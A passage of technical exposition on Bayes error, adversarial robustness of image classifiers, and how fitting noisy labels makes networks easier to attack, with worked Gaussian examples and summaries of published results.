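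With an ordinary error of at least 8%, the search without labels gave a limit on robust accuracy of about 90%. Requiring the errors to fall on ambiguous images, with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17, lowered the limit to about 82%. The best network at the time had a robust accuracy of 66% and an ordinary error of about 8%. Of its 34 points of robust error, 8 were ordinary error, about 2 came from concentration and about 8 came from the ambiguity requirement. These three factors don't explain the remaining 16 points. The 82% is only an estimate, and a better search could raise it, as the half-spaces did for the 2019 figures. Even more of the robust error would then be unexplained.

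## Irreducible error and what an attacker can make of it

In Zhang and Evans's analysis, images that people find hard to label accounted for about eight percentage points of the robust error on CIFAR-10. More data would not remove a classifier's mistakes on such images if the label is uncertain. How much these mistakes help an attacker depends on how common they are and where in the input space they occur.

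Let p(c | x) be the probability that an input x has the label c. A rule that picks the most probable label is wrong about x with probability 1 − max_c p(c | x). Averaging this over the data distribution gives the irreducible error, or Bayes error:

E[1 − max_c p(c | x)].

If 90% of the animals that would produce a certain photograph are cats and 10% are dogs, the lowest possible chance of a mistake on that photograph is 10%. This minimum depends only on the data distribution, not on the classifier or the training set.

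### Where irreducible error comes from

Classes usually overlap because the features leave out information that would determine the label. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) shows a photograph that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. The photographer would know which animal it was, but it can't be determined from the pixels. Low resolution has a similar effect. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) notes that the 28 by 28 pixel clothing images in Fashion-MNIST are ambiguous where the larger originals are much clearer.

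Some labels are judgements on which experts disagree. Ishida and colleagues treated the decision to accept or reject a paper at ICLR, a machine learning conference, as a classification problem. They converted reviewers' average scores into probabilities of acceptance, and from these estimated a Bayes error between 6.8% and 9.6% for each year from 2017 to 2023.

A model with two classes shows how the Bayes error depends on the features. The positive and negative classes are equally common and centred at μ and −μ. Each input is its class centre plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in every direction, and ‖μ‖ = 2σ, so the centres are 4σ apart. The Bayes classifier picks the nearer centre, so it misclassifies a positive input only if the noise moves that input more than 2σ towards the negative centre. The probability of this is Φ(−2), or 2.3%, where Φ is the standard normal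 cumulative distribution function. By symmetry, this is also the Bayes error.

If a second sensor measures the same features with independent noise, averaging the two readings divides the noise by √2. The centres are then 2.83 standard deviations from the midpoint instead of 2. The Bayes error falls to 0.23%, although the objects and the rule for labelling them haven't changed.

### Estimates for image benchmarks

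Nobody knows p(c | x) for photographs, so researchers have to estimate it. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) averages the labels of nearby examples, giving closer ones more weight. On artificial data with one feature and a true Bayes error of 14.27%, the method estimated the error as 14.26%. It is unlikely to work as well for images. According to the paper's error bound, halving the width of the neighbourhood in d dimensions requires 2^d times as many examples to keep the random error the same, or about a million times as many when d is 20.

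Ishida and colleagues avoid this problem by computing their estimate from labels alone. They ask many people to label each image and treat the share of votes for a class as the probability of that class. With two classes, the estimate is the smaller of the two shares, averaged over all images. Its random error shrinks as the number of images grows, regardless of how many pixels each image has.

They applied this to CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, after grouping the ten classes into two in four different ways. For all four groupings, the estimated Bayes error was higher than the test error of a vision transformer, which should be impossible. Overfitting to the test set did not explain this result, because the transformer also had a lower error than the estimate on a newly collected test set.

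The likely explanation is that the two sets of labels come from different procedures. The creators of CIFAR-10 found images by searching for class names, shrank them, and had people remove the mislabelled ones. The CIFAR-10H volunteers saw only the shrunken images and had to choose among ten classes, so they were less certain. When Ishida and colleagues scored the transformer against labels drawn from the volunteers' answers, its error was equal to the estimate or slightly higher. The estimate therefore describes how predictable the volunteers' answers are rather than the Bayes error for the official labels.

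Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, separated two sources of bias in estimates of the optimal error. One is having few votes per image, which lowers the estimate and, with only one vote per image, always makes it zero. For animals against vehicles in CIFAR-10, where the transformer's test error is 0.05%, they prove that 50 votes per image keep this bias below 0.28 percentage points. An earlier bound allowed 55.7 points.

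Excess doubt among the voters pushes the estimate up. To correct for this, Ushio and colleagues sort the images by their share of votes, fit a non-decreasing curve to the official labels, and replace the vote shares with the fitted values. If the votes at least rank the images correctly, the estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of images grows. Probabilities that only match the overall frequencies can still give a wrong estimate. When two classes are equally common, for example, assigning 50% to every image matches the frequencies perfectly but gives an estimated Bayes error of 50%, even if the classes never overlap.

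Ishida and colleagues estimated a Bayes error of 3.48%, with a margin of 0.08 points, for Fashion-MNIST split into tops and dresses versus everything else. That margin covers only the random choice of images, not the voters' excess doubt, which may be a much larger source of error. Zhang and Sun use similar vote-based figures, between 3.1% and 5.2%, for the ten-class versions of Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. But the best test accuracy that Pope and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 is 99.37%, so the Bayes error for its official labels is probably below 1%.

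### The lowest possible robust error

A small Bayes error can become a much larger robust error. In the two-class model, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can move every positive input by ε straight towards the negative centre, and every negative input by ε the other way. The two clouds keep their shape, but their centres are now only ‖μ‖ − ε from the midpoint. No classifier can have a lower error on the shifted inputs than their own Bayes error, which is

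Φ(−(‖μ‖ − ε)/σ).

The midpoint rule achieves exactly this figure. An attacker can make it fail only on inputs that are already on the wrong side or start within ε of the boundary. The formula therefore gives the lowest robust error that any classifier can have:

| Budget | Wrong without an attack | Pushed across by the attack | Lowest robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 0% | 2.3% |
| 0.5σ | 2.3% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
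| σ | 2.3% | 13.6% | 15.9% |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 47.7% | 50% |

With a budget of 2σ, the attacker can make the two clouds overlap completely, so no rule does better than guessing.

Adding the second sensor also lowers the robust error. It falls from 6.7% to 1.7% if the attacker can shift both readings by 0.5σ, and to 0.7% if the attacker can shift only one.

The model also gives a sense of scale for CIFAR-10, although photographs do not form two Gaussian clouds. A Bayes error of 0.6% corresponds to ‖μ‖ = 2.5σ. An attacker would need a budget of about 1.9σ to raise this error to 26%, the robust error of the leading network on RobustBench. That budget is three quarters of the distance from a class centre to the boundary. The usual budget of 8/255 per colour value changes most photographs far less than that, so irreducible error is unlikely to explain most of the 26%.

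The Bayes error alone doesn't determine what an attacker gains, either. Suppose the data form two tight clusters very far apart, and 2.3% of the objects in each cluster are exceptions that belong to the other class. The Bayes error is 2.3%, as before, but an attacker with a small budget can't move any input across the boundary, so the robust error is also 2.3%. Irreducible error helps an attacker when the uncertain inputs lie between the classes, because many other inputs are then close to the boundary.

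### Is an unavoidable mistake an adversarial sample?

A mistake on an unaltered input is not an adversarial sample, since nobody has changed the input. Whether an altered input counts depends on what fixes its correct label, and the two-class model contains three different cases:

- **An ambiguous input.** Near the midpoint, the features leave the label open. About 6.8% of inputs are so close to it that the more probable class has a probability below 90%. These inputs account for about three quarters of the Bayes classifier's mistakes.
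- **A clear input on the wrong side.** About 0.5% of inputs have features that indicate one class with more than 90% certainty, but they belong to the other. A dog that looks exactly like a cat from behind is an example. A person who sees only the photograph will probably make the same mistake as the classifier.
- **An input pushed across.** The classifier was right about the original, and the attacker has moved it over the boundary. If the attacker tampered with the measurement and left the object alone, the correct label is the same as before, and this is an adversarial sample.

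The explanation based on an adversarial space assumes a true classifier that assigns one correct label to every input. No such classifier exists when classes overlap, because two objects with identical features can have different labels. Defining the correct label as the most probable one solves this, but it also makes the Bayes classifier correct by definition, so it has no error set and no adversarial samples at any budget. The 6.7% and 15.9% in the table apply only when the correct label is the original object's label.

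For images, a person usually judges the correct label by looking at the altered picture. If a small change makes a slightly unclear cat look equally like a dog, the person can't be sure of the label either, but a benchmark would still count "dog" as a mistake.

### The classifier that minimises robust error

The adversarial Bayes classifier is the rule with the lowest robust error for a given data distribution and attack budget. The ordinary Bayes classifier can be found by choosing the best label for each input separately. The adversarial one is harder to find because the label given to one point also determines whether attacks on neighbouring points succeed.

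In the two-class model, the midpoint rule is best both with and without an attacker. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that with one feature this holds for budgets up to half the distance between the centres. For larger budgets, no algorithm can do better than giving every input the same label.

The two classifiers differ when the classes have unequal spreads. Suppose both classes are centred at zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The Bayes classifier assigns inputs between −1.36 and 1.36 to the narrower class. For a budget of 0.5, Frank's formula moves the boundaries out to ±2.35. This lowers the robust error from 51.9% to 45.5% but raises the ordinary error from 33.9% to 38.9%.

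They can also differ when attackers and noise affect the features differently. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, solve this case for two Gaussian classes. The lowest robust error is Φ(−‖μ − z‖/σ), where z is the allowed shift that brings the centres closest together. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can erase any feature whose class mean is smaller than the budget.

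For example, let one feature have a mean of 1.6σ in the positive class, and let 144 others each have a mean of 0.1σ. Then ‖μ‖ is again 2σ and the Bayes error 2.3%. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1σ, the best rule ignores all 144 weak features:

| Rule | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh all 145 features (Bayes classifier) | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| Use only the strong feature (adversarial Bayes classifier) | 5.5% | 6.7% |

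*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives the corresponding rule for ℓ2 attacks when the features have unequal or correlated noise. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, the Bayes classifier's weights are Σ⁻¹μ, so it relies heavily on features with little noise. The adversarial Bayes classifier's weights are (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, as if every feature had additional noise with variance τ, which increases with the attacker's budget. Kumano shows that making a classifier robust can therefore lower its ordinary accuracy, even with unlimited data.

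Sometimes the loss of ordinary accuracy is avoidable. In one of Frank's examples, inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the positive class has a probability of 25% below zero and 75% above it. If an attacker can shift each input by up to 0.2, every cut-off between −0.2 and 0.2 has the lowest possible robust error, 40%. The ordinary error is 25% with a cut-off at zero, but 30% with a cut-off at 0.2. An algorithm that minimizes only robust error could return either one.

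*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, October 2026) proves upper bounds on the distance between a robust classifier's boundary and the Bayes boundary. If the Bayes boundary is smooth, the distance within any bounded region is at most a constant times the budget ε. If it has corners, the distance is at most a constant times √ε. An earlier bound was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of features. Ignoring constants, with ε = 0.01 and 20 features, the earlier bound is 0.81, and the new bounds are 0.01 for smooth boundaries and 0.1 for those with corners.

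A small shift of the boundary reduces ordinary accuracy only slightly, because both labels are almost equally likely near it. For smooth densities and a smooth boundary, the loss in accuracy grows only with the square of the budget. This fits the finding by Wu and colleagues that generated pictures restored much of the ordinary accuracy lost to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Their result suggests that a robust classifier with enough data can stay close to the Bayes classifier.

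But the theorem's assumptions may not hold for photographs. The theorem requires a positive density of data everywhere, which rules out data on a thin manifold, and it requires one class to become clearly more common farther from the boundary. Its constants depend on the distribution and usually grow with the number of features. Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite training sets, but it needs at least about ε^(−1.5d) examples. For d = 20 features and a budget of ε = 0.01, that is 10⁶⁰ examples.

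### A lower bound from pairing inputs

Bhagoji and colleagues also showed how to calculate the lowest possible robust error without assuming Gaussian classes. If two inputs from different classes are no more than 2ε apart, an attacker can move both to the point halfway between them. Any classifier gives that point a single label, so it gets at least one of the two wrong. If 100 cats and 100 dogs include ten such pairs, with no animal in more than one pair, every classifier makes at least ten mistakes out of 200 under attack, a robust error of at least 5%.

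The same reasoning works for continuous distributions, where we match as much of one class as possible with points of the other at most 2ε away. This is a problem in optimal transport, the study of the most efficient ways to move one distribution onto another. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that, for two equally common classes, the lowest robust error is exactly half the share of each class that the best matching pairs up. In the two-Gaussian model with ε = 0.5σ, the best matching pairs 13.4% of each class, so the lowest robust error is again 6.7%.

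This bound can be positive even when the Bayes error is zero, unlike the limits from concentration of measure, which assume a classifier that already makes mistakes. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives further bounds from optimal transport, some of which account for the high-dimensional geometry of each class.

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the best matching for 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the classes were cats and horses. Adversarially trained networks had a robust error above the lower bound, and the gap grew with the ℓ2 budget. It grew most on CIFAR-10, where training failed completely at budgets above 1.5. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the classes were so far apart that the bounds were of little interest. The distance between the classes therefore does not explain why the networks failed on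 these images.

### Does Bayes error limit certified accuracy?

Zhang and Sun reached a more pessimistic conclusion about certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs for which a program can prove that no change within the budget causes a mistake. They report that the best figure on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 rose only from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. They calculate an upper limit of 67.49% and attribute it to Bayes error.

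Zhang and Sun argue that robust training extends each example's label to every point within the budget of allowed changes, so labels conflict where the neighbourhoods of different classes overlap. They represent this by blurring each class's distribution over that budget, and they prove that blurring never lowers the Bayes error. On Moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, the Bayes error rises from 8.54% to 9.24%. They count every blurred input within reach of the new boundary as an error and add the Bayes error of the rest. For Moons, this limits robust accuracy to 85.72%, just above the 84.24% that their certified network achieved.

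This calculation does not give a strict limit. In the two-Gaussian model with one feature and a budget of 0.5σ, it implies a robust error of at least 7.5%, but the midpoint rule achieves 6.7%. The calculation in effect counts the perturbation twice, by blurring the inputs and then letting the attacker move them again. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) starts from the same calculation.

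Zhang and Sun also prove a bound under a stricter definition, in which a classifier is robust at an input only if no other label could occur there. Gaussian classes overlap everywhere, if only slightly, so under this definition every classifier in the model has a robust error of 100%.

The CIFAR-10 calculation also needs the density of each class in 3,072 dimensions, which Zhang and Sun estimated from examples with a method that becomes unreliable when there are many dimensions. Later results also make their limit of 67.49% at 2/255 implausible. The network trained by Bartoldson and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255, and a classifier that withstands every change of up to 8/255 also withstands every change of up to 2/255. Attacks can miss mistakes, so 73.71% may be too high, but for the limit to hold, they would have to miss mistakes on more than 6% of the test images. The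 low certified figures more likely reflect the difficulty of training networks that a program can verify.

### How far apart are the classes?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between classes directly. For each image in four collections, they found the closest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest such ℓ∞ distances, with colour values running from 0 to 1:

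| Collection | Closest test and training image | Closest pair of training images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

They first removed a handful of images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, including duplicates with conflicting labels and a few very noisy pictures. After that, any two images with different labels were more than twice the budget apart, so an attacker could not move both to the same point.

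Yang and colleagues prove that if all natural inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier makes no errors even when an attacker can move each input by up to r. It labels each input with the class of the closest natural input. An input moved by at most r is still at least r from every other class, so its own class remains the closest, apart from ties at exactly r. They conclude that accuracy and robustness are compatible on these benchmarks and that current training methods are at fault. In their experiments, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy for two robust methods.

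The measurements show that a classifier could get every image in the collections right under attack, so neither overlap between classes nor the usual perturbation budget makes the robust error that researchers measure on these test sets unavoidable. But the theorem requires separation between all natural inputs, including those nobody has photographed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that close pairs may exist but are too rare to appear in the test sets.

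In high dimensions, a finite sample can look well separated even when the classes overlap substantially. Suppose the two-Gaussian model has 3,072 features and a sample contains 25,000 inputs from each class. Because the noise differs in every feature, the closest two inputs with different labels are typically more than 70σ apart. An attacker with a budget of 0.5σ could close only 1σ of that gap by moving both inputs, so the pairing method would give a lower bound of zero. The Bayes error is still 2.3%, and no classifier can have a robust error below 6.7%. Separation would be stronger evidence against overlap if images of the same class were much closer to each other than images of different classes.

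Zhang and Sun object that photographs always lose information, and that people disagreed on the labels of more than a third of the images in CIFAR-10H. This shows that some labels are uncertain, but an image counts if even one of about 50 votes differs, and disagreement doesn't measure how far apart the classes are. The 727 attacked pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid are more direct evidence. Although a camera might never produce such pictures, a change within the usual budget was enough to make the original label doubtful or wrong for about 7% of the test set. This happened even though the closest CIFAR-10 images with different labels are almost seven times that budget apart.

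## How noisy labels turn irreducible error into learning error

Uncertain labels also affect training. In the packing plant, one avocado in twenty is an exception, so about one training label in twenty differs from the most probable label for its reading. The Bayes classifier still predicts the most probable label, but many neural networks interpolate, meaning they fit every training example exactly, including those with wrong labels. Such a network gives the wrong answer at each mislabelled input, and usually in a small region around it.

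Suppose the plant trains a classifier on 1,000 avocados, 50 of them exceptions, and the learned rule matches the Bayes classifier except in an interval 0.00002 wide around each exception. The intervals cover 0.1% of the scale and add only 0.09 percentage points to the ordinary error. But an attacker who can shift a reading by 0.03 can reach three exceptions on average, and at least one from about 95% of readings. No rule could have predicted the 50 exceptions, but the learner created the excess error in the intervals around them by treating each exception as a pattern.

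### The chance of a mislabelled neighbour

The same calculation works in any number of dimensions. Suppose that a share η of the training labels is wrong, regardless of where the inputs lie, and that a random example falls within the attacker's reach of a given input with probability p. A single training example is then both within reach and mislabelled with probability ηp, so the chance that at least one of n examples is both is

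1 − (1 − ηp)^n.

With η = 1% and p = 0.001, the chance rises quickly with the size of the training set:

| Training examples | Wrong labels | Chance of one within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 99.995% |

More data therefore makes an interpolating model easier to attack, as long as the share of wrong labels stays the same. In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, more data had the opposite effect because the algorithm averaged the noise away instead of fitting it.

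Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove a version of this result for regression, where the model predicts a number. They call it the "curse of sample size". An attacker can move an input to the nearby training point with the largest noise, and a larger training set offers more points to choose from. In one simulation, they drew 80 noisy points from the curve x³ − x between −2 and 2 and compared several methods. The table gives the median squared error:

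| Method | No attack | Input shifted by up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, which smooths the noise | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Local polynomial with weights that force an exact fit | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Neural network with the smallest weights that fit exactly | 0.823 | 2.639 |

Forcing the local polynomial to fit the training data exactly adds little error without an attack, but under attack its error is five times that of the smooth version. A method allowed to miss each training value by a margin of order √(log n) can still be as robust as any other, up to a constant factor.

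Peng and Yang conclude that changing the architecture cannot make an interpolating network optimally robust. Their theorem concerns the hardest smooth function, in a fixed number of dimensions d, as the number of training examples n grows. The loss of robustness becomes severe once an attacker can shift an input by about n^(−1/d), which is roughly the distance between neighbouring training points. For 50,000 examples in a cube with sides of length 1, that distance is 0.00002 in one dimension but 0.58 in 20 dimensions, ignoring constants. The limit usually placed on an attacker's shift for CIFAR-10 is 0.031. The theorem therefore has little bearing on photographs, because neighbouring photographs are far apart.

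### How benign is benign overfitting?

Many large models predict well even though they fit noisy labels exactly, contrary to what statisticians used to expect. Researchers call this benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* reports that a residual network overfitted benignly on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all the theory of benign overfitting in neural networks requires far more dimensions than training examples.

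The "benign" in benign overfitting refers only to ordinary error. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2021) proved that any interpolating classifier has a high robust error under certain conditions. Suppose that a finite number of balls of radius r together hold a share c of the data, that each ball contains inputs of only one class, and that none of the balls is too improbable. With enough training examples, every ball is likely to contain a mislabelled example. Any two points in a ball are at most 2r apart, so an attacker with a budget of 2r can move every input in the ball to the mislabelled example. The robust error is then at least c.

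For example, suppose 1,000 separate balls each hold 0.1% of the data and 1% of the labels are wrong. By the theorem, about 1.15 million examples are enough for a 99% chance that every ball contains a wrong label, which makes the robust error 100%. The ordinary error can still be practically zero, because a classifier that is wrong only at the mislabelled points meets the theorem's conditions.

Sanyal and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial problem made from two MNIST images, one of a 0 and one of a 1. They created 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to the pixels of these images, then flipped a chosen share of the labels. When the pixel noise had a variance of 0.1, the examples of each digit were so alike that the network could not fit the flipped labels, and both its ordinary and its robust error stayed low. At a variance of 0.3, the network began to fit the flipped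 labels as their share grew, and its robust error rose rapidly while its ordinary error remained very low. As the theorem predicts, most successful attacks ended close to mislabelled training examples, with distance measured between activations in the network's last hidden layer.

They also gave random labels to part of the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets. Robust error rose sharply as the share of random labels grew, while ordinary error rose much more slowly, both in a convolutional network on MNIST and in three well-known architectures on CIFAR-10. With 10% random labels, DenseNet121, one of the CIFAR-10 networks, reached a robust error of about 80% at an ℓ∞ budget of only 0.004, or one step on the 255-step colour scale. With 70% random labels, a budget of 0.001 was enough to reach that error.

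### A general law and its limits

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the conditions on the balls. They take any bounded region that holds a share c of the data and let N be the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover it, where ε is the attacker's budget. If each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the input, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier that interpolates n examples has a robust error of at least c/4, provided that

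n ≥ (8N/(cη)) × log(2N/δ).

The proof considers only the more common of two classes, which makes up at least half of the region's data. It then discards the balls with the least data, leaving balls that still contain at least half of that class. Each remaining ball has enough data that it is likely to contain a mislabelled example, so at least a quarter of the region's data is vulnerable. With N = 1,000, c = 1, η = 1% and δ = 1%, the law requires about 9.8 million examples to guarantee a robust error of at least 25%.

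For images, N is enormous. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the law would need 10^784 examples to cover all MNIST-sized images at a budget of 0.2. Covering that space with boxes 0.2 wide would take about 10^548, which is also unattainable. A data manifold with few dimensions would need far fewer balls, but the explanation still fails. If the manifold has k dimensions, N grows like ε^(−k), so an attacker with a quarter of the budget needs 4^k times as many wrong labels. In the DenseNet121 experiment, seven times as many were enough, which would make k about 1.4, whereas estimates for CIFAR-10 start at about 9.

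A better proof could not close this gap without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal consider points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and a classifier that is wrong only at the mislabelled training points themselves. Random points on such a sphere are so far apart that hardly any new input lies near a training point. As the dimension d grows, the robust error tends to zero whatever the share of wrong labels, even with 1.01^d training examples (about 19 trillion for d = 3,072). Interpolating noise is therefore harmful only if other inputs lie within perturbation distance of a mislabelled example, or if the model makes the wrong region much larger than necessary.

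Networks appear to do the latter. Paleka and Sanyal trained a small network on 50 points close to a flat sheet in three dimensions, with 10% of the labels flipped. On the sheet, the wrong labels made only small patches vulnerable. But the network gave almost the whole area one label at 0.04 above the sheet and the other label at 0.04 below it, so a small step off the sheet could change the prediction for practically any point. All three runs showed this pattern. It resembles the dimpled boundaries of networks trained on a chessboard of points, and it would explain how a few wrong labels can make many images vulnerable, even images not close to them. An experiment with 50 points is too small to show that image classifiers behave the same way.

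### Where the wrong labels fall

Where wrong labels fall can matter as much as how many there are. In an example based on one by Paleka and Sanyal, half of all inputs fall into 10 common groups and the other half into 10,000 rare ones, and an attacker can move an input anywhere within its group but not out of it. The training set has 1,000 examples, 50 of them mislabelled. If the wrong labels fall at random, about 25 land in the common groups and only 8% of those groups have no wrong label, so an interpolating classifier has a robust error of about 46%. If all 50 fall into rare groups, they affect at most 50 groups, and the robust error can be as low as 0.25%.

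Randomly placed label noise is close to the worst case. Paleka and Sanyal compared it with a saboteur who chooses which mislabelled points to add. With twice the attack budget and a training set larger by a logarithmic factor, random noise causes at least half as much robust error as the saboteur does.

Human labelling errors do less harm than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) in which three people labelled each image and the majority decided. About 9% of the labels were wrong for CIFAR-10 and 40% for CIFAR-100. They trained separate networks to fit these labels, the original labels, and labels with the same share of random errors. On both collections, random errors made the network easier to attack than human errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network that fitted the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained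 on the original labels. The images that people mislabelled also tended to have few others like them.

This result weakens the link between irreducible error and adversarial samples in real photographs. When people disagree because an image is ambiguous or odd, their labeling mistakes cluster on such images, so the calculation with a uniform η overstates the danger to clear images. Experiments with randomly assigned labels show that label noise can make a network vulnerable, but they probably exaggerate how much it contributes to the vulnerability of ordinary networks.

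### Nearest neighbours and the number of votes

For nearest-neighbour classifiers, theory can separate the effect of uncertain labels from that of a small training set. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the majority label of the k closest training examples. With k = 1, it interpolates the training data. Suppose every label has a 5% chance of being an exception, so the Bayes error is 5%. The classifier then errs when either the new object or its neighbour is an exception, but not both. As the training set grows, its ordinary error therefore tends to 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%, which is less than twice the Bayes error.

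Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, prove that k-nearest neighbors with any fixed k loses its robustness as the training set grows, because the distance from an input to the nearest point with a different prediction tends to zero. They assume that the inputs have a density and that near the input both labels are possible, with probabilities that vary continuously.

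The proof places many small, separate balls within the attacker's reach of the input. With enough data, each ball contains at least k training examples, so no two centres share any of their k nearest neighbours, and the neighbours' labels are independent. There is a small chance that all k neighbours of a given centre have the less probable label. This chance does not shrink as the training set grows, and the number of balls can be as large as we like. With enough balls and data, some centre is almost certain to have k neighbours with the less probable label, and the attacker moves the input there.

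A larger k makes a wrong majority much rarer. The table assumes that 5% of labels are exceptions and divides the training examples within reach into separate groups of k:

| k | Chance of a wrong majority | Expected wrong groups among 1,000 examples | Among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.4 | 242 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 23 |
| 25 | 1 in 28 billion | almost 0 | almost 0 |

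Five neighbours would usually be enough for the smaller training set but not for the larger one. The number of neighbours, k, has to grow with the training set for the classifier to stay robust. Wang and colleagues show that k of order √(dn log n) is enough for n training examples with d input dimensions. The classifier is then robust wherever the Bayes classifier is, apart from a region that vanishes as n grows.

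An attacker can choose any neighbourhood within reach, so averaging repairs the fault only if the vote is right in all of them. Across all possible balls, the number of examples with a given label can differ from its expected value by an amount of order √(dn log n). If k is larger than that, no ball with k examples can have a share of wrong labels far above its expected value. Where the Bayes classifier's label is clearly more probable, the majority then agrees with it throughout the attacker's reach. A much smaller k is enough for ordinary accuracy, which only requires the vote to be right in most neighbourhoods.

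The required k is impractical for photographs. Ignoring constants, √(dn log n) for 50,000 examples is about 3,300 in 20 dimensions and 41,000 in 3,072 dimensions. Each CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 training images. Wang and colleagues leave open whether k has to be so large.

Where an input's label is certain, even a classifier that uses a single nearest neighbour becomes robust as the training set grows, except near the border between classes. MNIST is close to this case because few of its digits are ambiguous. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attacked an adversarially trained network with perturbations of 0.5, which reduced its accuracy on MNIST to 0%. A nearest-neighbour classifier still got 78% of the perturbed digits right, although the attack had not targeted it. When they attacked the nearest-neighbour classifier directly, the altered digits began to look like digits of the wrong class.

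### Training without fitting the noise

Instead of using a large k, one can clean the training set. Wang and colleagues use a vote among many neighbours to decide which training labels to trust. They then remove as few of the other examples as possible so that no two examples with different labels are within a chosen distance of each other, and run a one-nearest-neighbour classifier on what remains. In their tests, more than 95% of the neighbours had to agree. With 2,000 training points in two dimensions, and with 500 measurements of abalones, this classifier beat ordinary and adversarially trained nearest neighbours at every attack size when the attacker knew the classifier. On MNIST 1s and 7s, where data are sparse for the number of dimensions, it did slightly worse against small attacks and better against large ones.

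Stopping training early also helps, because networks usually fit wrong labels last. In the two-image experiment by Sanyal and colleagues, the network had fitted the correctly labelled examples by iteration 20, but not the flipped ones. It had far fewer adversarial samples at that point than at iteration 160, when it had fitted everything.

Adversarial training keeps a network from fitting some of the noisy labels. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. An ordinary network fitted all of them, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 training examples, 994 of which were mislabelled. But random labels on 15% of 60,000 digits should make about 8,100 of them wrong, so the adversarially trained network still fitted roughly seven out of eight wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks also failed to fit unusual but correctly labelled images, and then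 misclassified similar test images.

During long adversarial training, accuracy under attack often peaks and then falls on new images, even as it keeps rising on the training images. Researchers call this robust overfitting. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the hardest examples in CIFAR-10. When the network began to fit the 10,000 hardest training images after epoch 100, its accuracy under attack on test images dropped quickly, while its accuracy on the 10,000 easiest training images did not change. Larger attack budgets made the effect stronger.

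Leaving out hard examples raised robust accuracy above the 51.80% reached with the full training set. Because it is hard to know how many to leave out, Lee and colleagues also tried softening their labels. A softened label for a cat image gives some probability to the other classes instead of 100% to "cat", and harder images get more softening. They report that this also improves robustness on several datasets and with several training methods.

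An example can be hard to learn even when its label is correct. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, used various robust methods to train 60 networks of each of four designs on CIFAR-10. For each design, they counted the training images that all 60 networks got wrong at their peak robust accuracy. There were 8,979 for MobileNet-V2, a small network, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the largest network. Most of these labels can't be wrong, since larger networks learned the images robustly. But if a small network cannot represent the features that determine a label, it can't predict that label any better than a random one, and can fit it only by memorising accidental details.

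Lee and Chung studied this in networks that learn from the predicted probabilities of a robust "teacher" network. In their theoretical model, the student memorises noise if the teacher is confident about the unlearnable images, but can ignore those images if the teacher is uncertain about them. In their experiments on images, the teacher's uncertainty about these examples strongly indicated how robust the student became. This suggests that part of what looks like label noise depends on the network as well as the data.

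Another approach changes the loss. The usual loss grows without limit as the network's probability for a training label approaches zero, so a single wrong label can have a large influence. In *rSDNet*, Jana and Ghosh (2026) use a family of losses that reduce the influence of labels to which the network assigns very low probability. They report better resistance to both wrong labels and attacks on three image collections, with competitive accuracy on clean data.

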